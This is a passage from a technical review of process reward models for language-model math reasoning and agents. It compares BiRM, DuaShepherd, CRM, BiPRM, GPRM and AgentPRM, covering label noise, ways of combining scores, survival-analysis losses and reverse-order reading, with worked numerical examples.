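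The largest gap for that model, 63.4% against 61.1%, may be overstated. In the separate experiment on training set size, Chen and colleagues again trained Qwen2.5-7B with copied outcomes on 15,000 questions and 15 solutions each. The Gaokao2023 results are identical to those in the label comparison, but the MATH-500 result at N = 512 is 63.0% instead of 61.1%. They do not comment on the difference. They set β separately for each test set, so a different β for MATH-500 could explain it, though that is a guess. If 63.0% is the fairer figure, eight rollouts per step gained only 0.4 points over copied outcomes, which require no rollouts.

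Best-of-N is also an indirect test of these labels. Once a solution contains its answer, there is nothing left to sample, so all three methods give the last step the same label. The labels differ only on earlier steps, and the success estimates for those steps do not enter the final score. Any gain must therefore come from the effect of the earlier labels on the shared network during training. Beam search uses the estimates for earlier steps directly, so it would show more clearly whether better labels are worth the computation they require. Chen and colleagues do not report this comparison for beam search.

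### How noisy eight rollouts are

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, work out the error in the soft label. If the policy's true chance of success from a prefix is $V$, the number of correct rollouts out of $N$ follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a weighted coin. The share of correct rollouts is right on average, and its standard error is

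$$\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{N}}.$$

The standard error of 0.18 given earlier for eight rollouts is the maximum, which occurs when $V = 0.5$. Halving it would take 32 rollouts per step. A copied outcome is equivalent to a single rollout ($N = 1$), with a standard error of up to 0.5.

For candidates A and B, the standard errors are 0.16 and 0.17, each more than half the true difference between their chances of success. If the policy wrote eight rollouts from each, A's label would be higher than B's about 7% of the time and equal to it about 9% of the time. So in roughly one such pair in six, the labels would not rank B above A, although B's chance of success is twice as high.

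More training data can average out these random errors, but it can't correct for a mismatch between the model that writes the rollouts and the policy being scored. *Math-Shepherd* used one 7-billion-parameter model, Llemma-7B, to finish every solution, then used the resulting reward models to choose among solutions by policies of up to 70 billion parameters. More rollouts would not remove the resulting bias in the labels for those policies.

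Sun and colleagues prove that no other unbiased estimate based on the same $N$ results has a lower variance, so any improvement needs extra information. They get it from the next step, whose rollouts are already in the training data. A prefix's chance of success equals the average chance after one more step, taken over all the steps the policy might write next. The next step's label is therefore also an unbiased estimate for the current step, but it has added noise because the policy may have written an unusually good or bad next step. A weighted average of the two labels can have a lower variance than either.

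In their simulation, eight rollouts combined this way were about as accurate as ten. When choosing among 32 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, a value model trained on the combined labels picked a right answer 2.2 percentage points more often than one trained on the ordinary labels. This gain required no further sampling and was about as large as the biggest gap between label types in BiRM's comparison.

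### Predicting the reliability of the estimate

BiRM's formula treats a success estimate of 0.60 the same way whether it is reliable or little more than a guess. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* introduces BetaPRM, a value model from May 2026 that also predicts how reliable its estimate is. BetaPRM has no separate correctness score.

For each prefix, BetaPRM outputs a mean $\mu$, which is the success estimate, and a concentration $\kappa$, which is high when the estimate is reliable. Together they define a beta distribution, a curve over the possible chances of success from 0 to 1. Its standard deviation is

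$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

With $\mu = 0.6$, a concentration of 4 gives $\sigma = 0.22$, so the true chance could plausibly be 0.4 or 0.8. A concentration of 50 gives $\sigma = 0.07$.

BetaPRM learns reliability without labels for it, using the raw counts of successful rollouts out of 16 per prefix. Training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the count that occurred. Suppose $\mu = 0.6$. With a very high concentration, the model gives a probability of 20% to 10 successes and only 0.4% to 4 successes. With a concentration of 4, the probabilities are 8.6% and 4.3%. High concentration therefore lowers the loss where the counts usually land near the prediction and raises it where they scatter. The loss also penalizes high concentration when the prediction is far from the observed share of successes.

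To choose among 16 solutions, BetaPRM averages $\mu$ over each solution's steps and subtracts a penalty for the share of steps where $\sigma$ is above a threshold. On four benchmarks of problems with images, this method chose right answers more often than a value model trained on the plain share of successes, by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points depending on the base model. It was hardly better or worse at detecting wrong steps. The penalty and the threshold, like BiRM's β, are settings that the baseline does not have, and the developers picked them from a small grid, so part of the gain may come from tuning.

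The reliability estimate can also save computation. In another experiment, the system wrote four solutions and stopped if the best one was clearly ahead even after allowing for uncertainty. Otherwise, it picked another promising solution, cut it at a low-scoring or uncertain step, and wrote new continuations from there, up to 16 candidates in total. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always writing 16 solutions, with slightly higher accuracy on all four benchmarks. Replacing the learned $\sigma$ with $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, which depends only on the success estimate, lowered accuracy on every benchmark, so the concentration seems to carry information that the success estimate does not.

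BetaPRM needs the number of successes for each prefix. Its developers worked with image problems because they knew of only one public dataset that included these counts. BiRM's soft labels also contain them, since a label of 0.375 from eight rollouts means three successes. A bidirectional model could in principle learn $\kappa$ from these labels and lower β for prefixes where the success estimate is unreliable, instead of using one fixed β for a whole test set, but neither group tried this.

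## Should the two scores be added, multiplied or derived from one probability?

BiRM adds its two scores, so a high success estimate can make up for a very low correctness score. Multiplying the scores largely prevents this. Take two candidates, C and D, and the weight β = 3 that Chen and colleagues used for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500:

| Candidate | Correctness score | Success estimate | Sum with β = 3 | Product |
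|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 + 2.70 = 2.80 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 + 1.50 = 2.40 | 0.45 |

Adding the scores selects C, even though C's correctness score indicates a probable error, while multiplying them selects D. DuaShepherd, a bidirectional model from June 2025, multiplies the scores. Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM) instead derives its score from a single probability.

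### What multiplying changes

When the scores are added, the choice depends on β. C and D tie at β = 2, and five of BiRM's nine published weights are higher. The product needs no weight and can never exceed the lower of the two scores, so C would score only 0.10 even with a success estimate of 1.

The product depends on ratios, so doubling one score always offsets halving the other. Small errors therefore have a large effect when scores are close to zero. For example, a candidate with correctness 0.01 and success 0.90 scores 0.009, while one with correctness 0.03 and success 0.35 scores 0.0105. The gap of 0.02 in correctness, which could easily be noise, outweighs the gap of 0.55 in success. A single mistakenly low correctness score is also enough to get a good solution rejected.

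*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) analyses a similar choice for reward models that judge helpfulness and harmlessness. In its example, one response has a 0.9 probability of being good in each respect, and another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The reward models score in log-odds, and adding these scores gives a tie. Multiplying the probabilities, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms, favours the balanced response by 0.81 to 0.45. The paper recommends this method when the goal is a response that is good in both respects.

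Wang, Nagpal and colleagues assume that, for a given response, the two judgements are independent. Their argument needs this assumption because two separate probabilities do not determine the probability that both are true. Without it, D's probability of being both sound and successful could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.50, and C's anywhere from 0 to 0.10. D therefore ranks above C on this goal however the two judgements are related, but in closer cases the relationship could change the ranking.

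Someone who wants only right answers and trusts the success estimate should still prefer C. A sum can select C with a larger β. A product would also select C if the success estimate were raised to a power above about 3.7. DuaShepherd has no such exponent, so it always gives the two scores equal weight.

### How DuaShepherd gets its two scores

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *DuaShepherd*, built their model from two existing datasets, without new human labels or rollouts. They proceeded in four steps:

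1. They trained a correctness model on the human labels in PRM800K, counting neutral steps as correct.
2. They trained a second model on the hard labels from *Math-Shepherd*, which are 1 if any of eight rollouts reached the right answer. They call this model's output "potential".
3. They ran both models on the solutions in the *Math-Shepherd* dataset, which gave every step two scores between 0 and 1.
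4. They trained the final model to predict both scores.

The final model therefore learns from two other models' estimates and can inherit their errors. Wu and colleagues compared the potential scores with the original hard labels and found close agreement (F1 of 93.5%). To check the correctness scores, they had OpenAI's o1-mini find the first error in each of 1,000 solutions. Agreement was lower (F1 of 79.6%), and o1-mini also makes mistakes.

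Like BiRM, DuaShepherd has two linear layers on one shared network. Each layer's output passes through a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a label $y$ and an output $r$, each head's loss is the cross-entropy

$$-\left[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\right],$$

and training minimises the sum of the two losses. Like BiRM's squared error, cross-entropy trains each output towards the average of its labels, but it penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The final reward is

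$$R = R_{\text{correctness}} \cdot R_{\text{potential}}.$$

For an unfinished solution, potential differs from the chance of success, because a prefix with a chance of only about 0.08 already gets a hard label of 1 half the time. Replacing the hard labels with a model's scores does not remove this difference, because those scores estimate the hard label. For unfinished solutions, the product of the two scores therefore mainly favours prefixes that are sound and not hopeless, and does little to separate a fair chance of success from an excellent one.

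### Does the chain rule justify the product?

Wu and colleagues justify multiplying the scores by the chain rule of probability. Let $A$ mean that the steps so far are right, and $B$ that the solution ends in the right answer. Then

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A).$$

The second head would therefore have to estimate $P(B \mid A)$, the chance of success given that the steps so far are right. But it learns from all prefixes, including those with mistakes, so its output is closer to $P(B)$, the chance of success whether or not the steps are right.

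If both scores were perfect, it would not matter whether the second head's score was conditioned on the prefix's steps being right. The text of a prefix determines whether its steps are right, so a perfect correctness score is always 0 or 1. If it is 1, the condition adds no information, and if it is 0, the product of the two scores is 0 whatever the second head outputs.

Multiplying the two scores causes a problem when the model is unsure whether a step is right. Suppose it gives a step a 50% chance of being right, and the policy succeeds 80% of the time if the step is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. The overall chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. The probability that both the step and the answer are right is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, but the product of the two scores is 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225, because doubt about the step lowers both scores and is therefore counted twice.

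This can change which prefix ranks higher. Another prefix that is certainly sound and has a 35% chance of success has a product of 0.35. It would rank above the doubtful prefix, whose product is 0.225, even though the doubtful prefix is more likely to be both sound and successful (0.40 versus 0.35).

One remedy would be to train the second head only on prefixes whose steps are correct, or to weight each prefix's loss by its correctness label. DuaShepherd's dataset contains the needed labels, but Wu and colleagues do not report trying either.

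They also call the two scores "orthogonal", but they measured a correlation of 0.81 between them across solutions to MATH-500 problems by one policy. This correlation alone does not invalidate the product, since two scores can move together across solutions while the judgements on any single solution are independent. But the scores often give the same information. The correlation is 0.71 among solutions with right answers and only 0.39 among those with wrong answers, so a second score probably adds more information about wrong ones.

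The mistakes that Wu and colleagues plot support this. When they selected solutions by potential alone, many of the wrong selections had a correctness score near 0, like candidate C. When they selected by correctness alone, many of the wrong selections had a potential near 0. Multiplying the two scores gives a low result in both cases. However, it also marks down some solutions with right answers, because their correctness scores were low. Wu and colleagues suggest that the policy may have recovered from its mistakes in these solutions.

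The paper tested one other way to combine the signals, by multiplying the two labels before training and having a single head predict the product. When choosing among 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, this model picked a right answer 51.4% of the time, compared with 52.6% for two heads whose outputs were multiplied afterwards, a difference of only six problems. The paper advises against multiplying binary labels because a 0 in one makes the product 0 whatever the other is, but this is the right behaviour for a model meant to estimate the probability that both labels are 1. The real objection is that the head would no longer learn which of the two had failed.

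Neither Chen's group nor Wu's reports trying the other's rule on its own scores, so the case for multiplying the scores instead of adding them rests on arguments and the pattern of mistakes, without a direct comparison.

Multiplication is easier to justify when one factor is known for certain. *StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images and text, multiplies its reward for good steps by a check of the final answer. Better steps therefore increase the reward only if the answer is right, and a wrong answer leaves only a small reward for correct formatting. Because the check settles whether the answer is right, uncertainty about it can't be counted twice, but the check requires an answer key and a finished solution.

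### How CRM derives its score from one probability

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, start from a single event instead of two scores. The event is the solution entering what they call a wrong state, from which it can no longer reach the right answer. They write $z$ for the first step where this happens. If it never happens in a solution of $T$ steps, then $z > T$ and the final answer is right.

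CRM has one output per step, $h(t)$, the probability that the answer is lost at step $t$ given that it was not lost earlier:

$$h(t) = P(z = t \mid z \geq t).$$

The probability that the answer has not been lost by step $t$ is the product

$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \bigl(1 - h(k)\bigr).$$

The chain rule applies here because each factor is, by definition, conditional on the answer not having been lost earlier. The reward for a step is the change in $\log S$,

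$$r_t = \log S(t) - \log S(t-1) = \log\bigl(1 - h(t)\bigr).$$

Here is a three-step example:

| Step | $h(t)$ | $S(t)$ | Probability that the answer is lost exactly here | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.855 × 0.60 = 0.513 | 0.855 × 0.40 = 0.342 | −0.51 |

The rewards add up to −0.67, the logarithm of 0.513. The highest possible reward for a step is 0. The logarithm also penalizes a single disastrous step heavily, since a step with $h = 0.99$ lowers the total by about as much as 44 steps with $h = 0.10$.

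This mathematics comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that models the time until an event such as a patient's death. In *Deep Recurrent Survival Analysis*, Ren, Qin and colleagues (2018) had already trained a neural network to predict $h$ and to compute $S$ from it. Kan Ren, its lead author, also co-wrote CRM. In CRM, the event is losing the answer, and a solution with a right answer is like a patient who is still alive when the study ends.

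CRM's three losses also have the same form as those of Ren and colleagues. For a solution with a right answer, the loss is

$$L_S = -\log S(T),$$

which trains the model to give a high probability that the answer was never lost. For a solution with a wrong answer, training adds two losses:

$$L_W = -\log\bigl(1 - S(T)\bigr), \qquad L_z = -\log\Bigl[h(z)\prod_{k=1}^{z-1}\bigl(1-h(k)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

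$L_W$ is low when the model assigns a high probability to the answer having been lost somewhere, and $L_z$ is low when it assigns a high probability to the labelled step. In the example above, the loss is 0.67 if the final answer is right. If the answer is wrong and was lost at step 3, the loss is 0.72 + 1.07 = 1.79. If it was lost at step 2, to which the model assigned a low probability, the loss is 0.72 + 2.35 = 3.07.

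$L_z$ is essential because the other two losses depend only on $S(T)$. Reversing the three risks, to 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, leaves $S(3)$ at 0.513 and so changes neither loss. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained CRM without $L_z$, it picked a right answer from 128 solutions for 38.2% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 56.6% with $L_z$. Using $L_z$ on a tenth of the available data raised the 38.2% to 47.6%.

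*The Weakest Link Tells It All* describes a related problem. The researchers trained a model on final answers alone, using the highest error probability at any step as the prediction for the whole solution. The model soon gave useful scores only at the last step, as an ORM does. To prevent this, they replaced the maximum with a weighted average of all steps' error probabilities, giving higher ones more weight.

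CRM's product resembles the one that Lightman and colleagues use to score solutions. Their annotators stopped at the first bad step, so each step score is also conditional on the earlier steps being right, and the product estimates the probability that no step is wrong. They trained the step scores separately, while CRM also trains the product as a whole, which should reduce the penalty for length. If a right solution has 20 steps, $L_S$ lowers the risks until their combined effect is small. An average $h$ of about 0.003 keeps $S(20)$ at 0.95.

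### What S(t) means before the last step

Zhang, Shan and colleagues define $S(t)$ as the "probability of maintaining correct reasoning up to step t", but when deriving the step reward, they treat it as the likelihood of eventually reaching a right answer. These quantities differ until the last step, just as a patient's chance of surviving one year differs from the chance of surviving five.

Let $q_t$ be the policy's true chance of success from the prefix. By CRM's definitions,

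$$q_t = S(t) \times P(\text{the answer is not lost later} \mid \text{it has not been lost by step } t).$$

CRM computes only the first factor, so $S(t)$ is an upper limit on the chance of success. The two are equal at step $T$, when no steps remain. Suppose two prefixes both have $S(t) = 0.95$. One needs only a simple subtraction to finish, which the policy gets right 98% of the time, and the other needs a long case analysis, which it gets right 40% of the time. Their chances of success are 0.93 and 0.38, but a beam search guided by $S(t)$ would rank them equally. With an accurate estimate of success, it would rank the first one higher.

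$S(t)$ can also never rise, because every factor is at most 1. If the policy finds an idea that turns a hard problem into an easy one, its chance of success may jump from 0.3 to 0.9, but $S(t)$ can at most stay the same. This follows from the definition, because an answer is lost only when it can no longer be reached, so it cannot be recovered later.

In real solutions, a later step can correct an error. After the slip at step 3 of the algebra problem, one rollout in eight still reached 14, so by the strict definition the answer was not lost. If the model nevertheless gives that step $h = 0.9$, $S(t)$ stays at or below 0.1 even if the policy corrects the slip at step 4. The strict correctness standard in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* has the same property, although the paper's main analysis leaves out self-correction for simplicity.

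A false alarm is just as permanent. Suppose CRM gives an unusual but valid step $h = 0.3$, and two steps later the policy confirms the step's result by substituting it into the original equation. A reader of the whole solution would now trust the step, but CRM calculated its $h$ from the text up to that point and does not revise it, so $S(t)$ can never exceed 0.7 after that step.

$S(t)$ is trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s hard labels, so a prefix can get a bad label by chance even when the correct answer is still reachable. Difficult prefixes get bad labels more often, which probably makes $S(t)$ a somewhat better guide to the chance of success than its definition implies.

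CRM treats a solution with a right final answer as never having gone wrong, whatever its steps look like. For example, a solution that strikes out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 would train CRM to give every step a low $h$. $S(T)$ therefore estimates whether the answer is right, and a high value does not mean the reasoning is sound. BiRM and DuaShepherd differ from CRM here because their correctness labels come from judgements of the steps themselves.

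By the definition used here, CRM is not a full bidirectional reward model, because it combines features of correctness and success scores in one number instead of producing two separate scores. Like a correctness score, $S(t)$ accumulates damage from past steps, but it defines damage as the loss of a future right answer. In the earlier Game of 24 example, CRM could in principle reject the opening 4 + 4 = 8, which a pure correctness score would accept. However, $S(t)$ is not designed to identify which of the openings that can still reach 24 is most likely to do so.

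Adding a second head for the missing factor, the chance of not losing the answer later, would make the product a proper success estimate at every step. But a value model already provides that estimate with one head. DuaShepherd's product differs because its first factor concerns whether the steps are right. If its second head gave the correct conditional probability, the product would estimate the chance that the steps so far are sound and the final answer is right, which neither a value model nor CRM measures.

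## What changes when a model also reads the solution in reverse?

BiRM is bidirectional because it gives one score for the steps already written and another for what will follow. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses "bidirectional" to describe the order in which a model reads the solution. Its model, BiPRM, scores each step twice, once from the steps before it and once from the steps after it, and combines the two scores. Both scores predict the same label, so BiPRM is not a bidirectional reward model in the sense used so far.

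### One network, two reading orders

In the forward reading, BiPRM receives the question $q$ and then steps 1 to $T$ in order. In the reverse reading, it receives the question and then the steps from last to first, with the words inside each step in their normal order. The same network $f_\theta$ scores step $s_t$ both times:

$$r_t^{\rightarrow} = f_\theta(s_t \mid q, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}), \qquad r_t^{\leftarrow} = f_\theta(s_t \mid q, s_T, \dots, s_{t+1}).$$

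The first version, from August 2025, took the plain average of the two. The later version, published at the ACL conference in 2026, adds a small module called a gate, which sets a weight $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 for each step:

$$r_t = \alpha_t \, r_t^{\rightarrow} + (1 - \alpha_t)\, r_t^{\leftarrow}.$$

The score of a whole solution is its lowest step score.

In two examples from Zhang, Gao and colleagues, the gate weights the forward and reverse readings very differently. In the first, the policy gives the minimum of x² + 3x + c as c − 4.5 instead of c − 2.25. This step scores 0.46 in the forward reading, 0.05 in reverse and 0.05 in BiPRM, so the gate relied almost entirely on the reverse reading. In the second, the policy simplifies πr²/(2πr) = 20 to r²/r = 20, dropping a factor of 2. The step scores 0.01 forward, 0.63 in reverse and 0.18 combined, which implies a forward weight of about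 0.73. The reverse score is too high because the rest of the solution follows correctly from the false line.

In both examples, the forward reading alone scores the last step 0.00, which is enough to reject the solution. The reverse reading can help locate an error more accurately without changing which solution is chosen.

BiPRM trains on the hard labels from *Math-Shepherd*, so its forward score is closer to a success estimate than to a correctness score. The reverse score predicts the same label after the model has read the steps that actually follow. Since the last step contains the final answer, the reverse reading can also work partly like an outcome reward model (ORM), giving lower scores to every step of a solution whose answer looks wrong.

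### A false proof by induction

Zhang, Gao and colleagues motivate the design with a sequence that starts at $a_1 = 1$ and continues with $a_{n+1} = 2a_n + 1$. Its terms are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, and the right formula is $a_n = 2^n - 1$. Suppose the policy writes this instead:

1. The first two terms are 1 and 3.
2. This suggests the formula $a_n = 2n - 1$.
3. Assume $a_k = 2k - 1$. Then $a_{k+1} = 2(2k - 1) + 1 = 2k + 1$, as the formula requires.
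4. By induction, the formula holds for every n.

The algebra in step 3 is wrong, because 2(2k − 1) + 1 is 4k − 1, which equals 2k + 1 only when k = 1. In the forward reading, BiPRM scores step 2 when the formula fits every term written so far. In the reverse reading, it has already read the attempted proof, so if it detects that the proof fails, it can lower the conjecture's score too. If the policy had guessed $2^n - 1$, the proof would have worked, and the reverse reading could have raised the score of a step that looked like an unsupported guess in the forward reading.

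The question alone determines whether the formula is right, so strictly the later steps add no information about that. Computing the third term is enough to show that the formula is wrong, because the term is 7 and the formula gives 5. The later steps can save an imperfect model some of the work, but they can also mislead it. If BiPRM accepts the bad algebra in step 3, the false proof makes the false conjecture look better, much as the consistent ending did in the circle problem.

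### Later steps that exist and later steps that don't

BiPRM's reverse reading uses the continuation that the policy actually wrote, whereas a value model averages over continuations the policy might write. BiPRM therefore suits finished solutions, and Zhang, Gao and colleagues test selection only with Best-of-N, which chooses among them.

Reading in reverse loses most of its advantage in beam search. Suppose the search keeps one of two candidates for step 2, $2n - 1$ and $2^n - 1$, and neither has a proof yet. A good success estimate can already favour $2^n - 1$, but a model reading in reverse has only the question and the candidate step, without even step 1. It can revise its score for step 2 once step 3 exists, but by then the search has discarded the other candidate.

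One way round this is to finish every candidate before scoring it. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, do so with a model that reads the question, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the current step and all later steps, then writes an analysis and a verdict. They measured the cost of including the later steps in three uses of a 4-billion-parameter version:

| Use | Score without later steps | Score with later steps | Extra tokens |
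|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in finished solutions | 61.6 | 72.6 | 9.6% |
| Best-of-8 | 47.8 | 50.0 | 15.9% |
| Search with eight candidates per step | 48.6 | 55.0 | 71.7% |

Finding errors improved the most, by 11 points. The search improved by 6.4 points but needed by far the most extra computation, because the policy had to write an ending for each of the eight candidates at every step. The first two uses don't require the policy to write anything extra.

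The first row probably overstates the benefit of the later steps. Its scores are averages over PRMBench and ProcessBench, and 61.6 equals the average that Zhang, Jiao and colleagues report elsewhere for a version that lacks both the later steps and the verdicts on earlier steps. A version that lacks only the later steps averages about 64. If the other two rows also use the version that lacks both as their baseline, their gains include the effect of the verdicts too.

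A model can read a solution in reverse before the solution is finished. *LEDOM* (2025) describes a language model trained to predict text from right to left, and uses it to score partial solutions in a step-level beam search and to rerank complete ones. The model's score depends on how probable the earlier text is given the later text, which can be computed for any prefix. But the score only evaluates what the policy has already written and, unlike a success estimate, does not forecast the remaining steps.

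### Is BiRM really one-directional?

Zhang, Gao and colleagues criticise BiRM for predicting success from the prefix alone, so that no later step can change the score of an earlier one. They describe BiRM correctly, since Chen and colleagues define both of its scores on the question and the steps so far. How much this limitation matters depends on how the model is used. In beam search, BiRM must score each step before any later ones exist, and it can do so because it needs only the prefix.

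The objection is stronger for finished solutions, but it applies to only one of BiRM's two terms. BiRM takes its success estimate from the last step, after the network has read the whole solution. However, it scores the correctness of early steps without using later ones, so a correct step that is wrongly scored low keeps that score, as in CRM. If step 3 proves what looked like a guess in step 2, a reverse reading can raise the score of step 2, but BiRM cannot. BiRM does get some hindsight indirectly, because DeepSeek-V3 had the whole solution as input when it labelled the steps.

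Zhang, Gao and colleagues did not include BiRM in their comparison, so nobody has shown that a reverse reading selects better solutions than a success estimate. A model could also use both, scoring steps with BiRM during the search and adding a reverse reading when choosing among the finished candidates.

### How much BiPRM improves selection

The main experiment covers 54 settings, which combine three base models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, three training losses, three policies and two test sets (MATH-500 and GSM-Plus, which has 2,400 questions). In each setting, Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained BiPRM and an ordinary left-to-right model on the same data, had each choose from sets of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 solutions, and averaged each model's five accuracies.

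BiPRM outperformed the baseline in all 54 settings, with an average relative gain of 10.6%. The average score rose by about 3.8 percentage points, from 43.5% to 47.3%. The relative gain looks more impressive because some of the baselines are very low. The largest, 31%, is a rise from 25.9% to 33.9%. The gain was much smaller on Llama-3-70B-Instruct's solutions to GSM-Plus problems, where one ordinary model scored 70.75% and BiPRM scored 71.55%.

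Some of the ordinary models got worse as the number of candidates grew, which means they more often picked wrong solutions that they had scored too highly. The decline was clearest with Rho-Math-1B, the smallest base model. In one GSM-Plus setting, the ordinary version's accuracy fell from 43.6% with 8 candidates to 29.5% with 128, while BiPRM, which also reads the solution in reverse, fell only from 47.5% to 44.6%.

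On ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step, BiPRM reached an F1 of 30.2 against 24.6 for ordinary models, a clear improvement on a weak baseline. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues list 31.5 for a 7-billion-parameter *Math-Shepherd* model that reads only forwards, and 74.3 and 75.8 for the two sizes of GPRM. GPRM has different labels, newer base models and a written analysis before each verdict, so its higher scores aren't evidence against reading in reverse. But BiPRM's results don't show whether reading in reverse would help a model that is already good at finding errors.

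GPRM provides some evidence that seeing later steps helps a model judge earlier ones. Without the later steps, its F1 on ProcessBench fell from 72.3 to 56.3. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues attribute much of this to detours, where the policy takes a step that looks like a mistake but later puts it to good use. On PRMBench, however, removing the later steps lowered the score by only 1.3 points (72.9 to 71.6). They also say both versions are the same model with the same training. If they did not retrain it without the later steps, some of the drop comes from removing an input the model had learned to rely on.

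### Is it the direction, or just a second score?

Any second score can help by averaging out noise, whatever order the model reads in. Zhang, Gao and colleagues therefore compared BiPRM with two ordinary left-to-right models used together, which takes about as much computation. BiRM's own tests lack such a control. The results vary a lot between settings, as these two with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B show:

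| Policy and test set | One ordinary model | Two ordinary models | BiPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuggleMath-13B, GSM-Plus | 53.41% | 50.28% | 56.33% |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B, MATH-500 | 35.68% | 39.44% | 39.80% |

BiPRM beat a single ordinary model by 2.9 points. Its six-point lead in the first row is less informative because it is over a pair of ordinary models that did three points worse than one of them alone, which is odd for an ensemble. Plain averaging of the two reading orders scored 55.55%, so most of the 2.9-point lead came from the reverse reading and 0.8 points came from the gate.

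In the second row, adding another ordinary forward model gained 3.8 points, almost as much as the 4.1 gained by BiPRM, which adds a reverse reading. The difference of 0.36 points is less than two problems out of 500. The training settings list a single random seed, so it is hard to know how much either row would change with retraining.

The first version of BiPRM provides better evidence that the direction matters. On MATH-500, the reverse reading alone did worse than the forward reading alone in five of six settings, but a plain average of their scores beat both in all six. The errors in the two scores must therefore be partly different.

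The benefit also depends on how the scorer is trained. Zhan, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning*, study language models that fill in masked text in any order rather than from left to right. They took a scorer trained only on forward text and averaged its scores for forward and reversed inputs. Averaging did not help, because the scorer did no better than chance on reversed text. BiPRM avoids this problem by training on both orders and by reversing the order of the steps but not the words within them.

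### Cost and scope

Scoring a solution twice nearly doubles the computation, from 10.0 to 19.1 trillion operations in the measurement by Zhang, Gao and colleagues. The time per solution rose by only 5%, from 28.0 to 29.4 milliseconds, because the graphics processor had spare capacity to run both readings in parallel. On a processor already busy with other solutions, the increase in time would probably be much closer to the increase in computation. The second reading may be tolerable in Best-of-N, since writing the candidates usually takes far more computation than scoring them.

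BiPRM is less accurate on long solutions. On solutions of more than 1,024 tokens, its accuracy was on average 31% lower in relative terms than on the full test sets, or 38% lower with plain averaging instead of the gate. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH-500, for example, BiPRM's accuracy fell from 48.5% to 29.1%. Longer solutions tend to belong to harder problems, which must explain part of the drop, but 1,024 tokens is short for current reasoning models.

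BiPRM was trained and tested only on mathematics. In other kinds of text, later steps depend less tightly on earlier ones, so they may be less useful for judging them. GPRM offers a first result outside mathematics. Its 4-billion-parameter version found the earliest faulty step in failed AI agent runs 47% of the time, against 45% for a debugging method built on GPT-4.1. This diagnosis was also made after the fact, with the complete record of each run available.

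## How is progress towards the goal scored outside mathematics?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in an environment, for example by clicking links or calling a search tool, and reads the result before choosing its next action. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue that correctness is a poor standard for such actions because, unlike a false equation, a wrong action can be undone. An agent that opens the wrong page can press the back button. Their reward model therefore scores each action by how likely the agent is to succeed after taking it and how much the action changed that likelihood.

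*PRO-CUA* (2026) trains agents to operate computers, where several actions are often equally good. It points out that a reward for matching an expert's action may penalise valid alternatives. Its reward model instead judges whether an action fits what is on the screen, avoids repetition and advances the task.

Experts can often agree on whether an agent's action is correct, so Xi and colleagues overstate the case when they write that actions have no clear-cut correctness. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked experts to label 8,509 actions by tool-using agents as +1 (correct and helpful), 0 (reasonable but with little effect) or −1 (wrong or harmful). Two experts labelled each action independently and agreed 89.1% of the time, although both could consult suggested labels from three language models, which may have raised the figure. Misreading a tool's output or inventing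 evidence is wrong in much the same way as a false equation. The 0 label matters more here than in mathematics, because an agent often has to explore before it can know what will help.

Agents can't always undo their actions, such as sending an email. *Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 95% of failed tool-use runs could not be rescued by undoing the last action, and 76% could not be rescued even by undoing the last four.

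### Promise and progress in AgentPRM

AgentPRM gives each action one score, which Xi and colleagues call "promise". It estimates the final reward $R$ that the agent can expect if it takes action $a_t$ after the history $s_t$:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t, a_t].$$

If $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, promise is the success estimate from earlier sections. "Progress" is an action's promise minus the average promise of the actions the agent might take from the same position.

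Xi and colleagues assume that the environment always responds to an action in the same way and gives no reward until the end. The expected reward before an action then equals the expected reward after the previous one, so progress is the change in promise:

$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - Q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

Suppose an agent has to post a comment on a website, and its chance of success is 0.50. If opening the login page raises the chance to 0.60, that action's progress is +0.10. If the agent instead clicks an advert and the chance falls to 0.45, the progress is −0.05.

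Let $M_t$ be the model's score for action $t$ and $\hat Q_t$ its label. The training loss for the action is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(M_t - \hat Q_t\bigr)^2 + \beta\Bigl[\bigl(M_t - M_{t-1}\bigr) - \bigl(\hat Q_t - \hat Q_{t-1}\bigr)\Bigr]^2,$$

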